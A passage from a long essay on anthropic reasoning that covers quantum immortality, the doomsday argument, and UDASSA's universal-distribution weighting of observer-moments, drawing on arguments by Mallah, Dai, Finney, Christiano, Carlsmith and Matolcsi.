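Mallah's argument is compatible with the tail of very old survivors that the many-worlds interpretation predicts. Suppose your measure stays constant until you are 80 and then halves every ten years forever. The infinite tail adds up to only about 14 years at full measure, so about 15% of your total measure lies beyond the age of 80, and being younger than that is unsurprising.

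You might object that even if we were immortal, some people would still be in the first 80 years of their lives, and they would wrongly conclude that they were mortal. Mallah replied that the probability of being one of them would be zero, like the probability of getting exactly π when you pick a real number between 0 and 10. He argued that a method that fails only for them is more reliable than any theory in physics.

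The argument refutes a constant measure, but most relativists don't believe in one. They believe that every moment has a successor, which is also true of the halving tail. Mallah said in the 2009 thread that he assumed constant measure in an attempt to put the RSSA "in well-defined terms". His assumption does describe what happens if you renormalise a person's weight each time they might have died, and then ask which of their moments you are likely to be. Papaioannou refused to ask that question. He accepted that a random draw from all his moments might well pick one from his childhood, but said that this "is not how life works". He can't jump back into childhood, and when he anticipates the future he considers only the moments that follow his present one. Someone who takes the present moment as given in this way can't treat being young as evidence of anything.

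### Would absolute sampling make us newborns?

In his second reply, Standish accepted absolute sampling for the sake of argument. He said that if measure falls with age, then by Mallah's reasoning "we should be neonatal infants". He had already made this point in his book, calling it a *reductio ad absurdum* of Mallah's argument.

Whether it follows depends on why measure falls. As you get older you split into more and more versions, so any particular state at 30 has far less measure than a particular state at 4, but there are correspondingly more states at 30. If you split into N versions with 1/N of the measure each, the total is unchanged, and only deaths reduce it. Mallah guessed that about 10% of people die between 4 and 30, in which case a year at age 30 has 90% of the measure of a year at age 4.

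With losses this small, the first year of life is the most probable year, but not by much. If everyone lived to exactly 80, the chance of being in the first year would be 1/80. Standish's result requires measure to fall very steeply, for example by half every year, which would put half of the total in the first year. Mallah's version predicts roughly the ages found in a census, with some children, more adults and almost nobody who is extremely old.

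Standish conceded on 10 February that measure might fall slowly enough over the first 80 years to weaken the argument, and that his objection "may be overegged". He still rejected the ASSA.

George Levy doubted that splitting leaves total measure unchanged. He suggested that measure grows with entropy because more states become accessible, so even a 90-year-old's measure could be rising. Mallah answered that high-entropy branches would then be more probable than the Born rule implies, and unstable nuclei would decay faster than they do. His objection seems right if measure also determines the probabilities of ordinary measurements, as Mallah holds.

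### Immortality with amnesia

In 2001 Mazer suggested several ways that experience could be endless without our expecting to find ourselves old. The most radical was that every moment has at least a tiny probability of leading to every other moment, however different. If you fall off a cliff, the moments in which you survive have so little weight that their combined probability may be smaller than that of all the moments that are nothing like your present one. You might then wake up "from a dream of falling" as a completely different person somewhere else in the multiverse. Your experience would be infinite, but at any time you would be a finite organism with a finite memory.

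This idea, which Mazer later called immortality with amnesia, escapes the argument from age. If your experience keeps starting again in new lives, a typical moment has only a few decades of memories behind it, as our moments do now. But it may not be you who survives. On Ayaita's account of succession, a moment that doesn't remember the previous one can't be its successor, so waking up with a stranger's memories would mean that you had died and someone else's life had begun.

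Mazer also suggested, as he would again in 2004, that later copying adds to a moment's measure, which would favour young moments and so explain why you aren't old. In one example, a machine copies you to Moscow and Washington. A year later, it will duplicate the Washington copy 1,000 times if the Democrats win the presidency, or the Moscow copy 1,000 times if the Republicans win. If the later copies raise your chance of finding yourself in that city at the first step, you can infer from being in Moscow that the Republicans will probably win. Mazer noticed this consequence and accepted it as a strange effect, though it is a serious drawback of the suggestion.

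In *Forever and Again* (2018), Turchin defends quantum immortality against the objection that a person's measure falls with each death. Turchin argues that merging timelines can offset this decline. For example, two people who lose the memories that distinguish them may end up in the same state. On Mallah's accounting, however, a merger only pools existing measure. The person in the merged state may have more measure than either predecessor, but each death still lowers the total.

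Philosophers have since argued for something similar on other grounds. Huemer argues in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality* that if time is infinite in both directions and you could live only once, the probability that you would be alive now is zero. He concludes that, since you are alive, either the past is finite or people can live more than once. Jäger, in *Immortal Beauty*, thinks this argument fails but finds other cases in which a popular view of self-locating evidence should make someone confident of their own reincarnation. Huemer and Mallah both reject a hypothesis because it gives our situation probability zero, but they reach opposite conclusions because Huemer asks how likely you were to be alive now at all. Neither the ASSA nor the RSSA assigns a probability to being alive now, since both start from a moment in which somebody is already having an experience.

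### What it costs to reject quantum immortality

Philosophers of physics have continued the dispute without the list's acronyms. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that believers in many worlds can reject quantum immortality, but only by accepting views that many of them dislike. He directs his argument at what he calls the austere believer, who accepts the wavefunction and very little else. He considers only deaths that nobody could foresee, such as death by vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

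O'Brien also considers what you can infer if you have already survived the gun. The philosopher David Papineau denies that your survival supports the many-worlds interpretation. He argues that the interpretation guarantees that someone survives, but you have learned that *you* did, which is no more likely with many worlds than with one. O'Brien replies that this reasoning has the same form as an objection to using a multiverse to explain fine-tuning, the apparent fact that physical constants have just the values life needs. According to that objection, many universes make it likely that some universe permits life, but not that *this* one does. If you accept Papineau's argument, you should also give up the multiverse explanation. His argument also requires a self that is more than its physical and psychological properties, because otherwise "I am the survivor" just means that the survivor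 is the survivor.

Mallah seems to have a way to avoid both problems. Suppose 200 people out of ten billion try the experiment and about 100 survive. The chance that a randomly chosen person is a survivor is about 100 in ten billion, whether there is one world or many, so finding that you are a survivor is no evidence for either. Fine-tuning is different because a single universe with the wrong constants contains no observers. Mallah can therefore accept the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning and deny that surviving the gun is evidence for many worlds, without positing an essential self. But he has to treat himself as a random draw from everyone, including bystanders, which means accepting the ASSA. He makes an exception for someone who is the only observer ever to exist, survives many rounds and lives for a long time afterwards.

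O'Brien also asks what you should expect before the trigger is pulled. He distinguishes what will happen from where you will find yourself. The second question is conditional on your having successors, so branches without any are irrelevant to it, just as your income in a childless future is irrelevant to what kind of home you could give a child. This is effectively the relative rule, though he doesn't call it that. In his view, neither physics nor the decision-theoretic case for the Born rule determines which question you should care about. He thinks there is no fact about whether ignoring the dead branches is irrational unless we appeal either to the essential self again or to objective facts about what rational people must value.

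Mallah also says that no preference about future copies is correct or incorrect. He claims that the advocates of quantum suicide he has talked to want more total consciousness and have confused measure with probability. If he is right, they are making a mistake by their own standards, and this criticism doesn't depend on any special facts about value.

O'Brien tries to break the tie with a story. Humanity has relied on a new kind of fusion reactor for over twenty years when physicists discover that the reactors should have triggered vacuum decay within minutes. The theory passes every test, and people conclude that they live in one of the rare branches where the decay hasn't happened yet. They are terrified at first but get used to it, and O'Brien takes this as a sign that belief in immortality is easier to live with. But the story follows only the survivors, who would feel safe whichever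 side was right. It also assumes that they reason by the RSSA. Under the ASSA, if the theory is true, almost all observer-moments come before the reactors are switched on or soon after. Finding yourself twenty years past that point is then overwhelming evidence that the physicists are wrong.

### The doomsday calculation

The doomsday argument applies the same kind of reasoning to humanity as a whole. Bostrom defines your birth rank as your position in the sequence of all observers who will ever have existed. For simplicity, suppose that all observers are human and that every life contains the same number of equally weighted moments. Suppose also that there will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion humans in total, with equal probability. You then learn that you are roughly the 60 billionth.

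If you sample within each world, the chance of having your exact rank is 1 in 100 billion if the total is small and 1 in 100 trillion if it is large. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so even odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the small total, a probability of about 99.9%.

If you sample from the people in both candidate worlds together, the large world has 1,000 times as many people you could be. Before you know your rank, the odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of the large total. Learning your rank shifts the odds by the same factor as before, which brings them back to even.

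| Method | Odds of small to large total before using your rank | Effect of your rank | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample within each world | 1 : 1 | × 1,000 | 1,000 : 1 |
| Sample over both worlds together | 1 : 1,000 | × 1,000 | 1 : 1 |
| Take the present moment as given | 1 : 1 | none | 1 : 1 |

The "extra strong" SSA, whose reference class includes rocks and every other subsystem of the universe, cancels the shift in the same way, as Dai noted in a remark that Finney quoted in June 1999. If the universe contains T subsystems on either hypothesis, the chance of being the 60 billionth human is 1/T on both, so your rank doesn't favour either one. Being human at all favours the large total by 1,000 to 1, but having such an early rank favours the small total by the same factor. The cancellation depends on T being the same on both hypotheses. If the large total came with a universe that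 had 1,000 times as many subsystems, the whole doomsday shift would return.

The ASSA alone doesn't determine whether you should accept the doomsday argument. If the two population totals belong to rival theories and only one world exists, you treat yourself as a random sample of the people under each theory, and the shift toward the smaller total holds. If both worlds exist with equal quantum weight and you don't know which you are in, Mallah's measure is proportional to the number of people in each, which cancels the shift.

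Sampling across rival hypotheses as if both were real amounts to the self-indication assumption (SIA). Its drawback is that your existence alone makes you 1,000 to 1 confident of the large total. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* accepts this consequence, and its abstract states that anyone who rejects the SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

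The RSSA might avoid the doomsday argument by taking your present moment as given. Your birth rank is then given too, so you never ask how likely you were to have it, and the odds stay even. But the same restriction would stop Dai from learning about pi from the display in front of him, since that is also part of his present moment. A relativist who wants to learn from present evidence needs a further rule, and that rule may bring the doomsday argument back.

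This happens in Standish's version because your birth rank depends on your birth moment, the only moment he draws absolutely. If he draws it from the births within each world, the smaller total is favored by 1,000 to 1, and he should expect humanity to end fairly soon but to survive it himself. He could avoid the first conclusion by drawing from the births in all worlds together, which the list's founding idea that all possible worlds exist seems to allow.

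## UDASSA and simulation reasoning

You need a measure to get answers from the ASSA. Mallah based his on physics and on the number of times a computation runs, but if all possible worlds exist, there is no single physics to base it on. UDASSA ("universal distribution plus ASSA") uses the universal distribution, which weights every string of bits by how easily a computer can produce it.

### Weighting moments by the length of a program

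Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that it outputs a given string x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program p that outputs x. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The shortest programs therefore contribute most, and m(x) is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest one. A string of a million zeros has a large measure because a very short program can print it. A string of 1,000 coin tosses has a tiny one, because the program has to contain the tosses themselves.

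To apply this to minds, you encode an observer-moment as a string of bits, such as a detailed brain scan. More than a year before the ASSA had a name, Dai (1998) suggested in *possibilities for I and Q* that the probability of each "observer-instant" be proportional to its universal weight. He put off the question of identity over time. He thought probabilities for "I will observe X" were not real predictions because he had only his present experience and his memories, and so could never test them.

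Finney set out the combined theory in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) in July 2005, after the list member Bruno Marchal asked people to summarise their favourite theories. He assumed that only patterns of information exist, and that you are more likely to be a pattern with high measure. He conceded that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3. He had used rocks as a reductio against Dai in 1999, but he now replied that we should compare ourselves only with patterns of similar nature and complexity, which amounts to choosing a reference class.

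A program that spelled out a whole brain scan would be so long that its weight would be practically zero. Finney suspected that most of our measure comes from much shorter programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe with simple laws, in which observers evolve, and the second locates one observer-moment and prints it. If the parts take u and l bits, the program contributes 2^(−(u + l)), so the length of a moment's address matters as much as the length of its universe's laws. The address can't be left out. A tiny program that counts upwards forever will eventually reach every possible brain scan, but to print a particular one it must include the number at which to stop, and that number is as long as the scan.

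A bigger universe usually needs longer addresses. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) followed a proposal by Dai and multiplied each universe's measure by the fraction of its resources that the observer-moment uses. He predicted from this that the future will not contain vastly more people than are alive today, which is close to the doomsday argument's conclusion. He also predicted that we should be surprised to find ourselves as miniaturised or speeded-up minds, unless such minds are numerous enough to compensate.

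Finney worried that the theory might refute many worlds, because quantum branches multiply so quickly that locating one observer among them takes an enormous number of bits. He thought most of our measure might come instead from a single world whose apparent randomness is the output of a short formula. But the total measure of the branches need not be small, because there are enough of them to offset the tiny measure of each. If a branch has a quantum weight of 1/8, selecting it takes three random bits, which multiply its measure by exactly 1/8.

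That way of counting comes from the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who brought the idea to LessWrong in April 2011. He seems to have reached it independently, since he later added a note to *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* in which he calls it "exactly the same as UDASSA" and credits Dai. Christiano did not claim to derive the Born rule. On his account, the rule for selecting an observer is part of the laws of physics, and we accept the squared weights because they fit our observations.

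He was also trying to deal with infinite universes, in which there may be infinitely many copies of you and no way to pick one uniformly at random. Under UDASSA, distant copies have longer addresses. A simple code can write the nth position in about 2 log₂ n bits, which gives that position a weight of about 1/n², and these weights add up to a finite total.

### The chance of being in a simulation

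Suppose 1,000 simulated moments and one unsimulated moment all match your present experience. With equal weights, the chance that you are in a simulation is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. If each simulated moment takes k more bits to specify, the chance becomes

1000 × 2^(−k) / (1 + 1000 × 2^(−k))

With k = 10 this is about 49%, and with k = 20 it is about 0.1%. (Strictly, the 1,001 moments are one string with one measure. The calculation gives the share of that measure that comes from programs whose address leads to a simulation.)

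Numbering 1,000 things takes about ten bits. Suppose the shortest address for a simulated person first locates the computer, using as many bits as it takes to locate an ordinary person, and then specifies one of the 1,000 runs. The extra ten bits cancel the advantage of having many runs, so the chance that you are in a simulation is about half. With a million runs, the numbering would take 20 bits and the chance would still be about half. But if every run has its own address, just as short as the ordinary person's, each new run makes it more likely that you are in a simulation.

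*Summary of UDASSA*, a web version of Finney's account, supports the second view because it holds that "copies count", even exact ones. Christiano likewise gave two copies twice the weight of one person, because their addresses are about equally long. Neither proves that the shortest programs work this way, and no general method can find the shortest program for a string.

Christiano used the same counting for a puzzle about hardware. A computer two atoms thick is running a simulation of you, and someone slices it into two computers one atom thick, each of which continues the simulation. If the thick computer counts for no more than a thin one, slicing it doubles your weight, and you have to say when during the slicing this happens. The layers might already be able to run separately while they are still touching. Christiano preferred to count the thick computer double from the start. He argued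 that for every address that leads to you in a thin computer, there are two equally short ones in the thick computer, one for each layer.

Dai asked whether he could accept UDASSA's consequences. Suppose the person running your simulation will either move you to a computer half as thick or toss a coin to decide whether to shut you down. Both options halve your expected measure, so under UDASSA you should be indifferent between them, even though you would never notice the move.

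A later commenter argued that a computer's thickness needn't matter. Suppose the computer simulating you will lose one of its two layers if a coin lands heads. If your address is a set of coordinates, heads halves the number of addresses you have, so you should expect tails at odds of 2 to 1. But your address could be a program that finds the computer at an early time and then follows it. Such a program hardly changes when the computer gets thinner. It needs an extra bit only if the computer splits into two working halves, to specify which half to follow.

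This seems a good reply, but it brings back the link between successive moments that the ASSA was meant to avoid. In Dai's case of a copy that is copied again, a tracking program needs one bit to reach the original and two bits to reach each copy, which favours giving the original a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3. So UDASSA turns the old disagreement between the two rules into one about which kind of address is shorter.

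### Müller's relative version

The physicist Markus Müller, one of the two authors of the paper about Freya, had earlier applied the same mathematics to the relative rule. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, represents an observer's memories and present observations as a string x. The chance that the next bit is a is

P(a|x) = P(xa) / P(x)

where P is a version of the universal distribution and xa is x with a added at the end. The postulates don't mention an external world. Müller derives the appearance of one, because observers who have seen enough regularity will very probably go on seeing simple, probabilistic laws.

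Müller's theory also supplies the identity function that Maloney could not find, since a successor of x is x with another bit added. This means that observers can never forget anything, so he calls the postulates "deficient" and hopes to replace them.

Since every string has a longer one after it, no observer's experience ever ends, which Müller calls subjective immortality. In his example, Alice watches a meteorite that has a 99% chance of hitting Bob. She may well see him die, but he must go on to some further state, not necessarily one in which he sees the meteorite miss. If his chance of surviving in Alice's world is too small, what happens there no longer indicates what he will experience next, and the postulates don't determine what he experiences instead. Müller speculates that Bob would lose most of his memories and start again, much as in Mazer's immortality with amnesia, and he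 doubts that quantum suicide would work.

Müller holds that shutting down a simulation does not kill the simulated observer, because an observer is an abstract state that a computer can neither create nor destroy. He calls a simulation closed if it takes in no data from outside. What happens in a closed simulation is a mathematical fact whether or not anyone runs it, and he compares running it to watching a documentary about a war. Stopping the film doesn't affect the soldiers, and he considers ending a closed simulation equally harmless.

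In an open simulation, by contrast, the programmers intervene or talk to the person inside. The programmers' world then becomes part of the process that determines the chances of what that person experiences next, so torturing the person is a real wrong. Müller doesn't work out what the person would experience if the programmers then switched the simulation off. By analogy with Bob, the person would have a next state, but it might have little to do with their life so far.

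The question of what comes next doesn't arise under UDASSA. Switching off a simulation removes whatever measure its later moments would have received from our universe, but its earlier moments keep theirs.

### Why Dai gave it up

Dai had abandoned UDASSA by the time Christiano revived it. In September 2007 he sent the list two messages, one against each half of the theory. He later reposted them on LessWrong under the title *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

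The message against the ASSA describes a mad scientist who has uploaded you into a computer. He throws a ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of you. He then asks whether it landed on 0, and all the copies have to give the same answer. If you are right, he supports your family. If each copy counts equally, the ASSA makes you 91% confident that the die landed on 0, because 91 of the 100 copies across the ten outcomes are in that world. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer supports his family in nine worlds out of ten and the number of copies makes no difference to anything he cares about.

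One commenter replied that you can be 91% confident and still answer "no", since your family is paid once per world, not once per copy. That seems right, so the case doesn't refute the ASSA's probability, but Dai doesn't need that probability to choose well. Another commenter denied that UDASSA gives 91%, arguing that specifying which copy you are takes extra bits, which would bring the probability back to about 10%.

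In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) saw no reason to prefer any of the infinitely many universal computers, each of which has its own version of the universal distribution. The versions agree up to a constant factor, but Finney had already pointed out that one might still give heads the higher probability where another gives it to tails. He hoped that one computer would someday stand out as the natural choice. Müller instead accepts only the predictions on which all universal computers agree.

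Dai also objected that computation covers only a small part of mathematics. No computer can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The universal distribution therefore gives probability zero to worlds containing a device that can, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Dai worried that an AI built on UDASSA would deny that uncomputable phenomena exist "no matter what evidence it might observe".

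Marchal replied that even Peano arithmetic, a simple formal theory of the whole numbers, can prove that uncomputable things exist relative to itself. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, since you can prove that uncomputable functions exist and still assign zero probability to a machine that computes one. UDASSA gives positive measure to any finite list of the machine's answers, but it would always attribute the list to some computable process that had matched it so far.

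Dai tried basing a measure on the length of a description in set theory, but found similar problems. He then concluded that he didn't need an objective measure. Without the ASSA there is no sampling, and the remaining weights can express how much you care about different outcomes. He later commented on LessWrong that he had given up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory. In that theory, you choose a policy by its consequences across all the worlds where you might be following it, without first working out which observer you are. Even so, he told Christiano in 2011 that he was still undecided about whether the weights measure how much a moment exists or how much he cares about it.

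### Easy and hard people to find

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA in 2021 and was sceptical. He was open to using the universal distribution as a general guide to reasoning, but doubted that it helps much with anthropics. He granted that UDASSA handles infinite worlds better than its rivals, along with cases where the number of observers is unclear.

Carlsmith mainly objects that some people are easier to locate than others for reasons unrelated to them. Suppose identical people wake up in numbered rooms, and the shortest address for each is the room number in binary. His example uses a computer on which each extra symbol divides the weight by three, so you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10, which is 1010 in binary.

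If there are only rooms 1 and 2, you should be 75% confident that you are in room 1. You should therefore accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, since its expected value is $5. But if both people accept, they always lose a total of $40. Carlsmith did not believe he would walk out of room 1 three times out of four.

Carlsmith admitted that his example was a caricature. Nobody thinks room numbers provide the shortest addresses, and he argued that we have almost no idea what does. A program that picks a random observer divides a world's weight among everyone in it, so extra copies add nothing. With a program that picks out a place, each copy adds to the total. The first gives results like the SSA's and the second like the SIA's, and he found no good argument for favouring either. You could admit your ignorance and treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the people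 in the rooms, but then your answer wouldn't come from UDASSA. He was also unsure that the shortest programs divide neatly into a universe and an address, and Christiano told him that he didn't straightforwardly endorse that assumption either.

### Boltzmann brains, obelisks and printed worlds

In a 2026 LessWrong sequence, David Matolcsi wrote that he thought the best case for UDASSA was its treatment of Boltzmann brains, which are minds formed by random fluctuation. After the universe has run down, its particles may drift forever, and very occasionally some of them will form a brain with exactly your memories. Such brains would infinitely outnumber ordinary ones. But if one appears only once in 2^n moments, specifying when it appears takes about n bits, and n is astronomically large, so Matolcsi concluded that these brains have practically no weight.

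A commenter called Kaarel found a much shorter address for the Boltzmann brain. It locates the ordinary brain, then adds an instruction to search the far future for the first exact copy. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight, which is small but not negligible, contrary to Matolcsi's claim. Kaarel added that some universal computers would give the Boltzmann brain more weight by default, and that no further observation would correct this. Matolcsi amended his post but still considered the paradox largely resolved, because a millionth is not much and you can do little for your Boltzmann copies anyway.

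Müller argued that even 10^90 Boltzmann copies of Bob would make no difference to what Bob should expect next, because a program that searches the fluctuations for Bob's exact state has to contain a full description of that state, which makes it too complex to matter. Kaarel's shortcut seems to weaken this argument as well, because the program can use the ordinary Bob's address as the description.

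Matolcsi's objections to UDASSA rest on the fact that people can change how easy they are to find. A civilisation that builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe can be located by the description "the one with the largest obelisk". If specifying its location takes 60 bits without the obelisk and 40 with it, the obelisk multiplies the measure of everyone near it by about a million. Other civilisations then have a reason to build larger ones, and all of them may waste their resources competing.

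In his other case, people design an ideal world with unlimited time and resources and write a program for it that includes uploads of themselves. The program is far too long to have much measure and would take forever to run, so they print copies and spread them across the galaxies. A short program can then generate our universe, find its most common piece of text and run that text as a program. This gives the ideal world substantial measure, although nobody in our universe has run it.

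A reader suggested Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Matolcsi doubted this would help because, as he understood it, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so a larger obelisk could easily make up for it.

These cases count most heavily against the view that measure is a physical or metaphysical quantity, since it is hard to believe that printing a text makes a world more real. If the weights instead express how much you care, you can decline to care about obelisks. Matolcsi preferred this second view, but it left him with no reason to care so much about simplicity. He found it about as compelling to weight worlds by how dramatic they are.

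*PSA*, a LessWrong post that cites both Carlsmith and Matolcsi, finds neither an objective measure nor a caring measure satisfactory. It proposes directly adding up the infinitely many occurrences of each experience, using an arithmetic in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. The post acknowledges that this doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains, and that the totals would depend on the order of addition. The only principled order might be one that a universal computer supplies, in which case the choice of computer would matter again.
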